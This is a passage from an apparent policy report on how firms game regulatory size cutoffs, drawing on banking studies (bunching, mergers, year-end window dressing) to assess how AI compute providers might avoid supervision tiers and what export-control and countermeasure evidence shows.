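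The studies give a computing supervisor some reason to expect that companies behave more carefully when someone checks on them regularly. They can't tell it how much more carefully. The economists measured bad loans, lending and profits, which banks report every quarter under common definitions. Computing companies have no agreed equivalents, and the obvious candidates all have problems:

| Bank measure | Possible computing measure | Problem |
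|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | Customers whose identity turns out to be false | The number depends on how hard anyone looks |
| Swings in earnings | Hours of unplanned outage | It reveals nothing about theft or misuse |
| Growth in lending | New capacity switched on | Shortages of chips and power may matter more than supervision |
| Bank failure | Theft of a valuable model | It is rare, and the victim may never find out |

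The Italian inspections show that such figures can mislead. Reported bad loans rose after examiners came because banks stopped hiding them. A cloud company with a new permanent supervisory team might likewise report more break-ins and more false customers, and a critic could cite this as proof that supervision had made things worse.

There are also probably too few hyperscalers ever to determine statistically whether permanent teams at them work. Hirtle and colleagues had 2,959 observations of top banks, with two matches for each, and some of their results were still only weakly significant. Five hyperscalers observed every quarter for ten years would give 200 observations, and no smaller company would be a convincing match for Google.

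Neoclouds are a more promising subject. Suppose a supervisor had 40 of them in its middle tier and randomly chose 20 to examine every year, while examining the others every two years. After two years, it could try to open ten accounts under false identities at each company, for a total of 200 attempts in each group. If 30 percent of the attempts succeeded in the group examined less often and 15 percent in the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few very careless companies had happened to land in the same group. The supervisor would then have evidence about computing that studies of banks can't provide, although only about customer checks at medium-sized firms.

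## How banks have gamed size cutoffs

A cutoff gives every bank near it a reason to change its size, or at least the size it reports. Economists have found that some banks stop growing just below the cutoff, while others stay there until they can buy a rival and move well past it. The largest banks shrink for a few weeks around the date when regulators measure them. These practices are usually legal, and legislators who dislike big banks may welcome some of them.

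### The arithmetic of a cutoff

Suppose that crossing a cutoff adds a fixed cost C to a bank's annual expenses, and that each extra dollar of assets earns an annual profit of r. A bank that grows x dollars past the cutoff gains r × x and pays C, so the growth is profitable only if x is more than C ÷ r. If C is $50 million and r is 1 percent, x has to be more than $5 billion. The table applies these illustrative figures to a cutoff at $100 billion.

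| Assets | Extra yearly profit, compared with stopping at the cutoff | Extra yearly cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $101 billion | $10 million | $50 million | Loses $40 million |
| $103 billion | $30 million | $50 million | Loses $20 million |
| $105 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Breaks even |
| $110 billion | $100 million | $50 million | Gains $50 million |

A bank with enough good customers to reach $103 billion does better by staying just below the $100 billion cutoff, while one that can reach $110 billion does better by crossing it. We should therefore expect to see many banks just below the cutoff and few just above it, and banks that cross should prefer to do so in a single jump.

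In the 证券时报 report, banks quoted costs of tens of millions of dollars a year for crossing $100 billion, which is consistent with a C of $50 million. If C were $20 million, the bank would need to grow $2 billion past the cutoff, and if C were $90 million, it would need to grow $9 billion past it. But banks that want higher cutoffs have a reason to quote high costs.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, instead infer the cost of crossing a cutoff from banks' behaviour. Without cutoffs, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If many banks cluster just below a cutoff, crossing it must be expensive, and a larger cluster implies a higher cost. They applied this method to American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which added requirements at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. They estimate that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41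 percent of its annual profit, and that crossing $50 billion cost a further 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs together came to $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers.

Surveys of banks had produced much higher figures, such as 1.8 and 9.9 percent of profit. The estimates from behaviour don't cover the $100 billion cutoff, so they can't disprove banks' claims about it, but they are a good reason to treat banks' figures as an upper limit.

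The same estimates show that C ÷ r can badly understate how much growth a bank will give up to stay below a cutoff. A bank with $10 billion in assets earned about $160 million a year, so C, at 0.41 percent of that, was roughly $650,000. Dividing C by an average return of 1.6 percent gives about $41 million of growth, yet Alvero and colleagues estimate that even banks that would otherwise have held $11 billion in assets stayed below $10 billion. In their model, a bank pays more for funding as it grows, so its last dollar of assets earns almost nothing, and it can give up its least profitable billion dollars of assets with little loss of profit.

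### Stopping just below the line

The debit-card cap that begins at $10 billion in assets roughly halves what a bank can charge shops. Banks above that size also face examinations by the consumer bureau and, until 2018, had to run their own stress tests every year. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, counted how often banks reported assets just below and just above $10 billion in the five or so years before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Among quarterly reports of assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the act to 77 percent after it. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

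Banks also became less likely to cross the $10 billion line. Before the act, banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets moved above the line and stayed there for the next four quarters in 25 of 167 cases, or 15 percent. Afterwards, they did so in 16 of 217 cases, or 7 percent.

Alvero and colleagues found that banks crowded just below $10 billion and $50 billion after the act set cutoffs there, but not before. They found no crowding at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers. These comparisons make the evidence convincing. Finding more banks below a cutoff than above it would prove little by itself, because smaller banks always outnumber larger ones.

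Which requirement banks were avoiding is less clear. This matters for a supervisor whose tiers would change only the number of examinations, because the debit-card cap is a price rule unrelated to supervision. In 2018 Congress dropped the stress tests for most of these banks but kept the cap, and the estimated cost of crossing $10 billion then fell by about half, though that result is based on a single year of data.

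Better evidence that some banks will stay small to avoid a tougher examination comes from the Community Reinvestment Act, which requires banks to serve their whole communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. After a reform in the mid-1990s, banks with more than $250 million in assets faced a more rigorous assessment than smaller ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes significant bunching of banks just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004. The researchers found none at that size between 1986 and 1993, and none at $150 million or $350 million, where the assessment didn't change.

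Economists disagree about whether borrowers bear some of the cost when a bank limits its growth to stay below a size cutoff. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the cutoffs increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged businesses higher interest rates. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets cut back on securities instead, with no difference in their loan rates or the number of small-business loans they made. They also point out that Bouwman and colleagues studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and which mostly come from the very largest lenders. The effect on a typical local business was probably small.

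Fewer banks are near the higher cutoffs, so the evidence there is thinner. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic pattern at $50 billion or $250 billion in 2016. Researchers got a better test when the 2018 law and the tailoring rule removed the $50 billion line and set new ones, including $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares the years before and after, using data from 2016 to 2023:

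| Cutoff | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (removed) | About 75 percent of reports between $40 billion and $60 billion were below the line | The crowd thinned, and banks crossed upwards about twice as often |
| $100 billion (new) | Banks were spread fairly evenly between $80 billion and $120 billion | A crowd formed at around $90 billion |
| $250 billion (redrawn) | Almost three quarters of reports near the line were below it | A slightly larger crowd formed below it |

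Some banks still grew past the new cutoffs. Five passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. With so few banks, one or two decisions can create or hide a pattern. The pandemic also sharply increased bank deposits during these years, and inflation then raised the dollar value of loans, so some banks crossed a cutoff without choosing to.

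In early 2025, six regional banks had just under $100 billion in assets and five were within $50 billion of the $250 billion cutoff, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The second group is weaker evidence that banks limit their growth to stay below a cutoff, because a bank with $205 billion in assets can grow by another $45 billion before reaching it.

### Crossing in one leap

Few banks stay below a cutoff permanently. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, Ballew and colleagues found only three below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached the cutoff, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then grew faster by buying other banks. They earned less on their assets while they were holding back growth.

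Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew also report in *Bright Lines* that banks approaching $10 billion became significantly more likely to buy another bank than similar banks had been before the Dodd-Frank Act. They paid more and chose larger, riskier targets, so a cutoff meant to make banking safer encouraged some banks to take on other banks' risks.

If a bank with $9.5 billion in assets buys one with $1 billion, it ends up with $10.5 billion and has all the new costs with little extra income to cover them. If it buys one with $4 billion instead, it can spread the same costs over $13.5 billion.

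When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with itself over time, the effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. They also couldn't repeat the analysis at higher cutoffs, because they found only 25 acquisitions by banks near $50 billion and four by banks near $250 billion.

Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010 and still existed at the end of 2024:

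| Size at the end of 2024 | Median growth per year | Median growth per year without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion | 4.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| $10 billion to $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Above $50 billion (4 banks) | 17 percent | About 7 percent |

Without their mergers, the 57 banks in the middle row would have grown hardly any faster than the banks that stayed small. That fits the idea of a leap, but it would also be true if cutoffs had no effect, because any list of banks that became much bigger will include many that bought others. Banks also merge for other reasons, such as when a chief executive retires without a successor.

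Inflation also pushes banks over fixed cutoffs. American prices rose by about 40 percent over those years, so a bank that had $7.2 billion in assets in 2010 and only kept pace with prices would have passed $10 billion without growing in real terms. Such a bank can't stay below a fixed cutoff for long unless it shrinks in real terms, which makes waiting for a good merger more attractive.

### Shrinking for the reporting date

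A bank can change its size for a week more easily through its trading activities than through its loans to families and businesses, which last for years. In a repo, for example, a bank sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often within days, which makes the deal a short loan with the bond as security. A bank that lets its repos expire in late December and starts new ones in January looks smaller on 31 December than it does for most of the year.

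The largest banks have a good reason to lower their year-end figures, because the international G-SIB rules use those figures to calculate a score that decides how much extra capital each bank must hold. The requirement rises in steps of 0.5 to 1 percentage point of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are). For a bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, half a point is €5 billion of capital.

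*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2018) estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro-area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. Eight were G-SIBs, and 14 others also had to report their scores. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at banks that didn't have to report, about 5.5 points at those that did, and about 14 points at G-SIBs. A G-SIB moves up a step every 100 points, so a 14-point drop affects a bank's step only if its score is already close to a cutoff. Among the banks that had to report, those closest to a cutoff reduced their scores more.

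Repos were a main cause of the fall in scores. Banks in the top quarter for repo activity reduced their scores by about 7 points more than other banks. Their scores fell for size, links with other financial firms and cross-border business, because one repo with a foreign bank adds to all three.

Banks had other reasons to shrink in December besides the G-SIB score. European banks also reported their leverage (capital compared with total exposures) at the end of each quarter, and their contributions to a European rescue fund may have given them another reason. Banks were already making their year-end accounts look better before the G-SIB rules existed.

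Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, separated the effect of the G-SIB rules from that of these other causes. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 of the world's largest banks, which included the years before the extra capital requirement began in 2016. They compared banks that expected to be just below a step with banks that were above one or far from one. The two groups behaved alike at first, but after 2016 the banks just below a step began to cut their derivatives at year-end much more than the others did.

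Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end drop in derivatives to the G-SIB rules. That is nearly half of the drop and 3 to 5 percent of the world total. These are notional amounts, the sums on which banks calculate the payments they owe each other, and the money at risk is far smaller. Repos also fell, by hundreds of billions of euros, but the economists are less sure that the G-SIB rules were the cause.

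Studies of single countries and regions reach similar conclusions, though with less certainty. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs cut their exposures at reporting dates about twice as strongly as other banks. The Bundesbank reports that the effect was strongest at banks that were close to a step or already had a high requirement. Berry, Khan and Rezende studied how American G-SIBs lower their capital surcharges, but Naylor and colleagues think that small samples and short periods limited what this study and similar ones could establish.

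Window dressing can affect which tier a bank falls into as well as how much capital it holds. A few EU banks appear to have avoided G-SIB status in some years, according to research described by Investment Executive. Window dressing can also affect banks that don't do it, because the international score measures each bank's share of a world total. When a few large banks shrink in December, the total falls and the other banks' shares rise.

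### Choosing a supervisor in Europe

A euro-area bank that passes €30 billion moves from its national authority to the ECB and gets closer attention, so a bank with a lenient national authority has more to lose by crossing than one with a strict authority. Governments had settled on the €30 billion figure well before the ECB took over in November 2014, which gave banks near it time to shrink. Staying out then was also easier than getting out later, because a bank already classed as significant has to wait three years to leave ECB supervision.

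Shrinking before the handover is hard to interpret, though, and so are the lending cuts that Fiordelisi and co-authors found. A bank that shrank from €33 billion to €31 billion may have been preparing for the ECB's examination, or may have tried to escape it and failed to get below €30 billion. A researcher could separate the two motives by comparing banks just above €30 billion with banks at, say, €60 billion, which faced the same examination but had no realistic chance of avoiding it.

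Because of the ECB's national tests, the incentive to stay below €30 billion applies mostly to banks in large countries such as Germany, France and Italy.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Regulators have a remedy for each of these tactics, but economists have tested few of them directly.

| Tactic | Remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking for the reporting date | Average the figures over the year | Fairly good, from comparisons between countries |
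| Stopping just below the line | Replace one large step with several small ones | Fairly good, from changes to American cutoffs |
| Dropping below the line for a short time | Make banks wait before they leave a tier | Little, though the logic is sound |
| Splitting one company into several | Count all affiliates together | Indirect |
| Shrinking only the measured activity | Use several indicators | Mixed |
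| Staying below every published line | Let the supervisor move a firm up | Individual cases |

Averaging makes a short dip almost useless. Suppose a bank needs a score below 230. It scores 240 for eleven months, then cuts its score to 220 in December. It succeeds if only the year-end score counts, but its monthly average is still 238. To bring the average below 230, it would have to cut its December score below 120, half its usual level. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would average daily or monthly values, and the Basel Committee had consulted on a similar change two years earlier.

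The best evidence for averaging comes from leverage rules. Other researchers had found more window dressing in the euro area, and Behn and colleagues attributed this mainly to a difference in reporting. When they wrote, American and British banks had to calculate their leverage from daily figures, while euro-area banks used quarter-end figures.

Averaging doesn't deter banks from staying below a cutoff all year. The Federal Reserve already uses a four-quarter average to decide when a bank enters Category IV, and banks still cluster below $100 billion. Alvero and colleagues got very similar cost estimates whether they measured a bank's size by its quarter-end assets, its four-quarter average or its lowest of the last four quarters.

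Smaller steps address that problem. If the $50 million in the earlier example came in five steps of $10 million, at $100 billion, $110 billion and so on, a bank would need only $1 billion of growth to make crossing each step worthwhile. The record supports this, since the crowd is larger at $100 billion, where stress tests and liquidity requirements begin, than at $250 billion, where existing requirements mostly become tighter. The Cleveland Fed thinks this difference in step size may explain the pattern.

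Yet smaller steps help less than the simple arithmetic suggests. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the extra cost at $50 billion, relative to profit, was about a quarter of the cost at $10 billion. It still held back banks that would have been about 4 percent above the cutoff, compared with 10 percent at $10 billion. With several small steps, a small cluster of banks may therefore form just below each one. The Federal Reserve's proposal would also narrow the steps in its version of the G-SIB surcharge, which now rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score.

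A cost that rises smoothly with size would work better than any set of steps. If a bank paid 0.1 percent of whatever it held above $100 billion, and nothing on the first $100 billion, each extra dollar would earn 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, and growing would always increase the bank's profit. Supervisory fees can work this way, and so can examiners' hours, up to a point, since a team can start with two people and grow with the firm.

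Slow exit prevents a bank from leaving a tier by shrinking for one quarter, but it also makes crossing the cutoff by accident more expensive. At a yearly cost of $50 million, an accidental crossing costs a bank about $50 million if it can leave after one year and about $150 million if it must wait three. A cautious board would then stay further below the cutoff, so a long wait may well increase bunching. None of these studies has tested whether it does.

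Counting affiliates together is the simplest way to stop a firm from splitting up to stay under a cutoff. Otherwise, a holding company with $18 billion in assets could own two $9 billion banks and keep both under a $10 billion cutoff. Ballew and colleagues note that American law prevents this, which is probably why economists describe banks slowing their growth or merging, but not splitting up.

Using several indicators makes gaming harder only if a bank can't lower all of them with a single action. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that a rule with a single test can create "cliff" effects, but it also says asset cutoffs are transparent and leave little room for evasion. The G-SIB score has about a dozen indicators, depending on the version, but banks still manage to reduce it because derivatives alone affect six of them. The ECB's tests are more independent of each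 other. A bank can sell bonds to get below €30 billion in assets, but that won't easily change its rank among the banks in a small country.

When supervisors have discretion over which banks to supervise more strictly, banks can't be certain that staying below a size cutoff will spare them, so they have less reason to bunch there. The ECB, for example, took over supervision of Revolut before Revolut met any size test. However, a discretionary power that starts at a fixed size can create another cutoff. After 2018, more banks bunched below $100 billion, where the Federal Reserve's power to apply enhanced standards begins, than below the statutory cutoff of $250 billion.

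These remedies do little about mergers, the most visible response to a cutoff. Regulators have to approve bank mergers anyway, so they can ask whether a deal would make sense without the cutoff. They can also use the two banks' combined size from the first day, instead of waiting for an average to reflect it. Smaller steps would also help, because a bank that loses little by crossing has less reason to buy a large and risky partner.

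### Too low, or too abrupt

Banks say this avoidance shows that the cutoffs are arbitrary and distort business decisions, and they want higher ones. Zywicki (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Regulatory Tripwires*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. Zywicki accepts that fixed cutoffs promise simplicity and certainty, but argues that poorly calibrated ones create "compliance cliffs" and can replace real thinking about risk.

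Bunching below a cutoff shows that crossing it is costly, but not that the cutoff is too low. If Congress moved a $100 billion cutoff to $200 billion and kept the same requirements, a bank with $199 billion in assets would have the same reason to stop growing. This is roughly what happened after 2018. The bunching at $50 billion thinned out, and banks began to bunch below $100 billion instead. The Cleveland Fed regards some bunching as normal wherever rules become stricter in steps.

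Banks arguing that a cutoff is too low would need to show that supervising firms just above it costs more than it is worth. Bunching gives an estimate of only the cost, and that estimate is fairly low. In Alvero and colleagues' model, the Dodd-Frank cutoffs reduced the output of companies that depend on bank loans by about 0.02 percent. The model omits some factors, such as nonbank lenders, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The value of supervision just above a cutoff is much harder to estimate, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that it isn't zero.

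Some avoidance may even be useful. Liberty Street Economics asks whether the fear of crossing $10 billion is a "bug or feature", since the failure of a very large bank can endanger the financial system and cutoffs discourage banks from getting that big. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size. This reasoning doesn't justify keeping a bank at $9.9 billion, since nobody thinks a bank with $11 billion in assets threatens the system. It is more persuasive for G-SIBs, whose scores fell every December but also over the years, as the score's designers had intended.

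The banks' complaint is therefore a better argument for smaller increases in requirements at each cutoff than for higher cutoffs. They have a stronger case about inflation, but if the cutoffs rose with inflation, just as many banks would cluster below them.

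## How computing companies could stay below a cutoff

A computing company can change who owns the chips, who leases them and which legal entity signs the customer contracts without touching a machine. If a cutoff depends on any of those facts, the company's measured size can fall while its computing capacity stays the same. The company can't briefly shrink the way a bank does when it lets short-term loans expire and grows again a week later, because the chips are already installed, cooled and wired into a network.

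No supervisory cutoff for computing exists, so nobody has observed a provider avoiding one. The evidence comes from business structures that companies adopted for other reasons, American export controls on chips, and inferences from banking.

### Which bank tactics carry over

| Bank tactic | With AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking for the reporting date | Hard with installed machines, easier with legal title or the start date of a new data hall | Inferred from banking |
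| Stopping just below the line | Expensive while customers want more capacity | Inferred from banking |
| Crossing in one leap | Likely, since one large contract can double a neocloud | Fast growth is observed, the motive is inferred |
| Splitting one company into several | Possible unless the law combines affiliates | Predicted by analysts of export controls |

Stopping growth to stay below a cutoff would usually cost a company more than the supervision it avoids. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A neocloud that goes without 10,000 of them gives up about $175 million a year in revenue. Even if only 5 percent of that would have been profit, it loses nearly $9 million a year, while a permanent supervisory team might cost it $5 million. Setting up a separate company costs far less. Computing companies therefore probably have less reason than banks to stop growing and more reason to change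 their legal structure.

### Ordinary structures that would distort the count

Companies set up joint ventures, leases and resale deals to raise money, share risk or get capacity quickly, so these structures aren't evidence that a company is trying to stay below a cutoff. But each would make at least one measure of a company's size misleading.

A special-purpose company is a separate legal entity that holds one set of assets, often so that lenders have a claim on those assets alone. A joint venture is a company owned by two or more other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or developers share ownership of some of xAI's data centers, and will share ownership of Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building. Such structures would distort a company's measured size under a cutoff based on total assets or owned chips. Suppose a company operates 300,000 H100-equivalents,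 but 200,000 of them belong to a joint venture in which it has a 20 percent stake. Its total is 100,000 if only chips in its own name count, 140,000 if its share of the venture's chips also counts, and 300,000 if every chip it operates counts.

Leasing could also keep a company below a cutoff. CoreWeave leases its buildings, so a cutoff in megawatts could apply to the landlord if the landlord holds the electricity contract. A company that leases chips would look small if the cutoff counted only owned chips. Total assets are a somewhat better measure, because American and international accounting rules require listed companies to put most leases longer than a year on their balance sheets. But a contract for a cloud service often isn't a lease if the provider can choose which machines do the work, so two companies with the same access to chips can report very different assets.

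Several companies can also divide a single site. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), different companies may own an AI data center's building, own its chips, guard the site, run the network security and use the machines. This would distort any measure of a company's capacity at one site. If five companies each own 20,000 H100-equivalents in the same building, none reaches a cutoff of 50,000 per site, even though a fast network could join all 100,000 into one cluster.

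When a company resells another's computing capacity, as Microsoft does with neocloud capacity, the chip owner does not hold the customer records. If Microsoft sells that capacity through another reseller, only that reseller knows who the user is. A cutoff based on revenue would then count the same capacity three times, once for each company, while a cutoff based on owned chips would leave out the only company that could identify the user.

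Customers can also make a provider look less important by splitting their work among providers. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several. Such splitting would distort a ranking of providers by the capacity they rent to frontier developers, and it would weaken any duty that depends on one customer's total use at one provider. For example, if providers had to report customers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer that used 4 × 10²⁵ at each of three providers would exceed the threshold overall, but none of the three would have to report it. Splitting a single training run this way is technically difficult, but serving a finished model from several clouds is much easier.

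### The AI Diffusion rule and its exemption for small orders

The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. It governed exports of AI chips rather than the supervision of companies that run them, but it had a size limit, a definition of a single buyer and a large reward for staying below the limit.

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could obtain chips fairly freely within those countries. BIS kept its existing strict controls for China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on quantity.

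BIS set the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Because the limits were in TPP, buyers couldn't get more computing power under them by switching to faster chips. The yearly limit for a small buyer, 26.9 million TPP, was equivalent to 1,699 H100s or fewer than 500 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

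A buyer in the middle group of countries needed no license within that yearly limit. Above it, BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached an allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027 combined. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to double that. Companies that passed a demanding security review had separate, much higher limits.

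CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the country allocations an admission that enforcement has practical limits. The United States would reduce the number of spare chips that could reach China instead of watching every buyer. But small orders did not count toward a country's allocation, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out, so the allocation did not limit them. Ten unrelated buyers that each used the full exemption for three years would together have received about 51,000 H100s, more than the country's allocation, without a license.

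BIS had tried to prevent one buyer from posing as several. It applied the yearly limit to the ultimate parent company, added together shipments from all sellers and excluded sales through distributors. Sellers had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer within 30 days, and to notify it before any shipment equivalent to about 200 or more H100s. The certificate was the weak point because it relied on the buyer's own statement that it was still within the limit, which a seller could hardly check against its competitors' sales. BIS could have added up the certificates, but the total would have been right only if the buyers were really separate companies.

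Patel and colleagues called the exemption a loophole. They predicted that smugglers who already bought in small quantities would carry on, though they would leave more records. They also expected the government to have trouble with shell companies, which they said Huawei had used to obtain restricted chips and equipment. Defenders of the rule replied that most orders were below the limit, so the exemption spared ordinary buyers. Patel and colleagues thought it would spare many smugglers too, since their orders would also be below the limit. In much of the Middle East and Central Asia, the exemption even loosened the controls, because buyers there had previously needed a license for any quantity.

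Some former officials suggested lowering the exemption to perhaps 500 H100s, according to the law firm Steptoe. Exceeding a country's allocation over three years would then have taken 34 unrelated buyers instead of ten. That would have been harder to organise and easier to notice, but more universities and ordinary companies would have needed licenses. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic also asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, partly to curb smuggling.

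### What happened before and after the rule ended

According to the research company Kharon, BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies had to comply. BIS never enforced the rule, so the prediction about shell companies is untested.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 540 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. That is less than a third of what one buyer could have received in a year under the exemption, though C4ADS thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher. The shipments fit the prediction that smugglers buy in small quantities, but the exemption can't be the reason, since it never took effect.

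The evidence that corporate boundaries matter is stronger. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, it left unclear whether sellers still needed a license to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The Commerce Department did not announce that it would enforce such a requirement until May 31, 2026. In the meantime, the most advanced American chips may have gone to subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but no official count exists.

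FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats these sales as illicit and cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. The region was also building many data centers, which would explain part of the surge. Whether the sales required a license is also disputed, and a buyer that believed they didn't had little reason to hide. If the reports are right, a large company can get around a rule that goes no further than the local subsidiary without hiding its identity. The new guidance closed the gap but let buyers keep running chips they already had.

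The government considered another system of size tiers in early 2026. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that a draft offered lighter treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. At Patel and colleagues' conversion rate, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the old exemption. The draft later disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system, and an official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

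BIS formally removed the Diffusion rule in November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is the rule on remote access, with its threshold of roughly 760 H100s for customers from China and other embargoed countries. Several of its provisions would also be useful to a computing supervisor:

- Sellers and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.
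- The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- The rule still applies if the chips have changed hands since the original sale.

On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to assess whether their sites might count as linked, and whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The advice shows that a definition of linked sites can quickly give companies a reason to redesign their networks, though it is ordinary legal advice and a company that follows it may simply be complying.

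### Countermeasures and their gaps

A supervisor could count each chip toward the company that decides who may use it, whoever holds legal title. The invented company with the joint venture would then have 300,000 H100-equivalents no matter how it arranged the ownership. The Diffusion rule would have partly done this by requiring both the owner and the operator of a large fleet to get authorization under its security review. But companies can share control. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. SpaceX can presumably cut off access if Anthropic breaks the contract, but Anthropic decides what runs there from day to day. The law would have to specify which of those powers counts as control.

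**Combining affiliates and linked sites.** If the law counts everything under one ultimate parent together, creating subsidiaries doesn't help a company stay below the cutoff. Patel and colleagues show how far ownership rules can reach by pointing out that Volvo would have counted as Chinese under the Diffusion rule because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. But the method fails when nobody can identify the owners. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials have investigated, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and has a web of owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If ownership is this hard to trace at such a large importer, a supervisor could easily miss connections among dozens of small ones.

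Combining companies too readily causes the opposite problem. If an investment fund owned a quarter of each of three competing neoclouds, treating them as one company would put all three in a stricter tier without good reason. Combining linked sites leaves a gap, because a customer can divide some kinds of work among sites that have no special connection.

**Naming one operator.** For leased and resold capacity, the law could require every contract to name one operator, the company that can grant and cut off access to the machines. Until the companies agreed on an operator, the supervisor could count the capacity toward all of them, which would give them a reason to agree quickly. The Diffusion rule had a looser version for small orders. If a company based in an allied country bought chips for another company to operate, it could count them against the operator's yearly limit instead of its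 own. But the buyer made that choice, and would naturally pick whichever limit had more room.

The named operator may still not know who the final user is. If a neocloud supplies Microsoft, which supplies a reseller, the named operator would probably be the neocloud or Microsoft, while the reseller would have the customer's name. The reseller would need its own duty to keep records, and its supplier would need to tell the supervisor that the reseller exists.

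A supervisor could also ask every provider to report its largest customers, then add up each customer's use across providers. This would work well for OpenAI, which has no reason to hide its name. But Welch and Fist (2024) warn in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that a customer rich enough to train a leading model can also afford shell companies and false identification. The method would therefore work badly for customers that have a reason to hide their names.

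Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips, so a supervisor could compare their sales with the capacity that operators report. This might reveal a provider that never registered, without relying on that provider's honesty. However, Epoch AI notes that sellers often deliver to server assemblers instead of to the company that will run the chips. Chips also take time to install, and perhaps 4 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. That is more than five times CoreWeave's probable fleet at the time, so a large undeclared operator could easily go unnoticed in the totals.

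Matching serial numbers would be much more precise. The Diffusion rule had a weaker form of this check. Companies that passed the security review would have reported the number and type of chips at each facility twice a year, along with any they had lost, moved or resold. Even a perfect match would show only where a chip is and who is responsible for it, not who is using it.

Tax authorities in many countries can disregard an arrangement if its main purpose is to avoid tax. A computing law could include a similar anti-avoidance clause that lets the supervisor treat two companies as one if they separated mainly to stay below a cutoff. The clause would cover structures that legislators did not foresee, and it might deter lawyers from designing them. But purpose is hard to prove when the same structure has an ordinary use. A joint venture like the one for Hyperion brings in outside money, so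 any company could give that as its reason for forming one. A broad clause would also make it harder for an honest company to predict its tier, and predictability is one of the main advantages of a size cutoff.

Disputes over such a clause could also take too long. L-Bank's appeal alone took two years, and in that time a neocloud that doubles in size every nine months would become more than six times as large. A supervisor would therefore need the power to keep a company in the stricter tier until the court decides.

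## Where the cutoffs would fall under three schemes

The example in this section sorts eight firms into four tiers: continuous supervision, a yearly examination, an examination every two or three years, and registration with random checks. It shows which firms would be near a cutoff, because only those have reason to rearrange their contracts to avoid it. The cutoffs are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them. Six of the firms are real, and the other two, a mid-sized neocloud and a small reseller, are invented because public estimates don't cover firms of their size.

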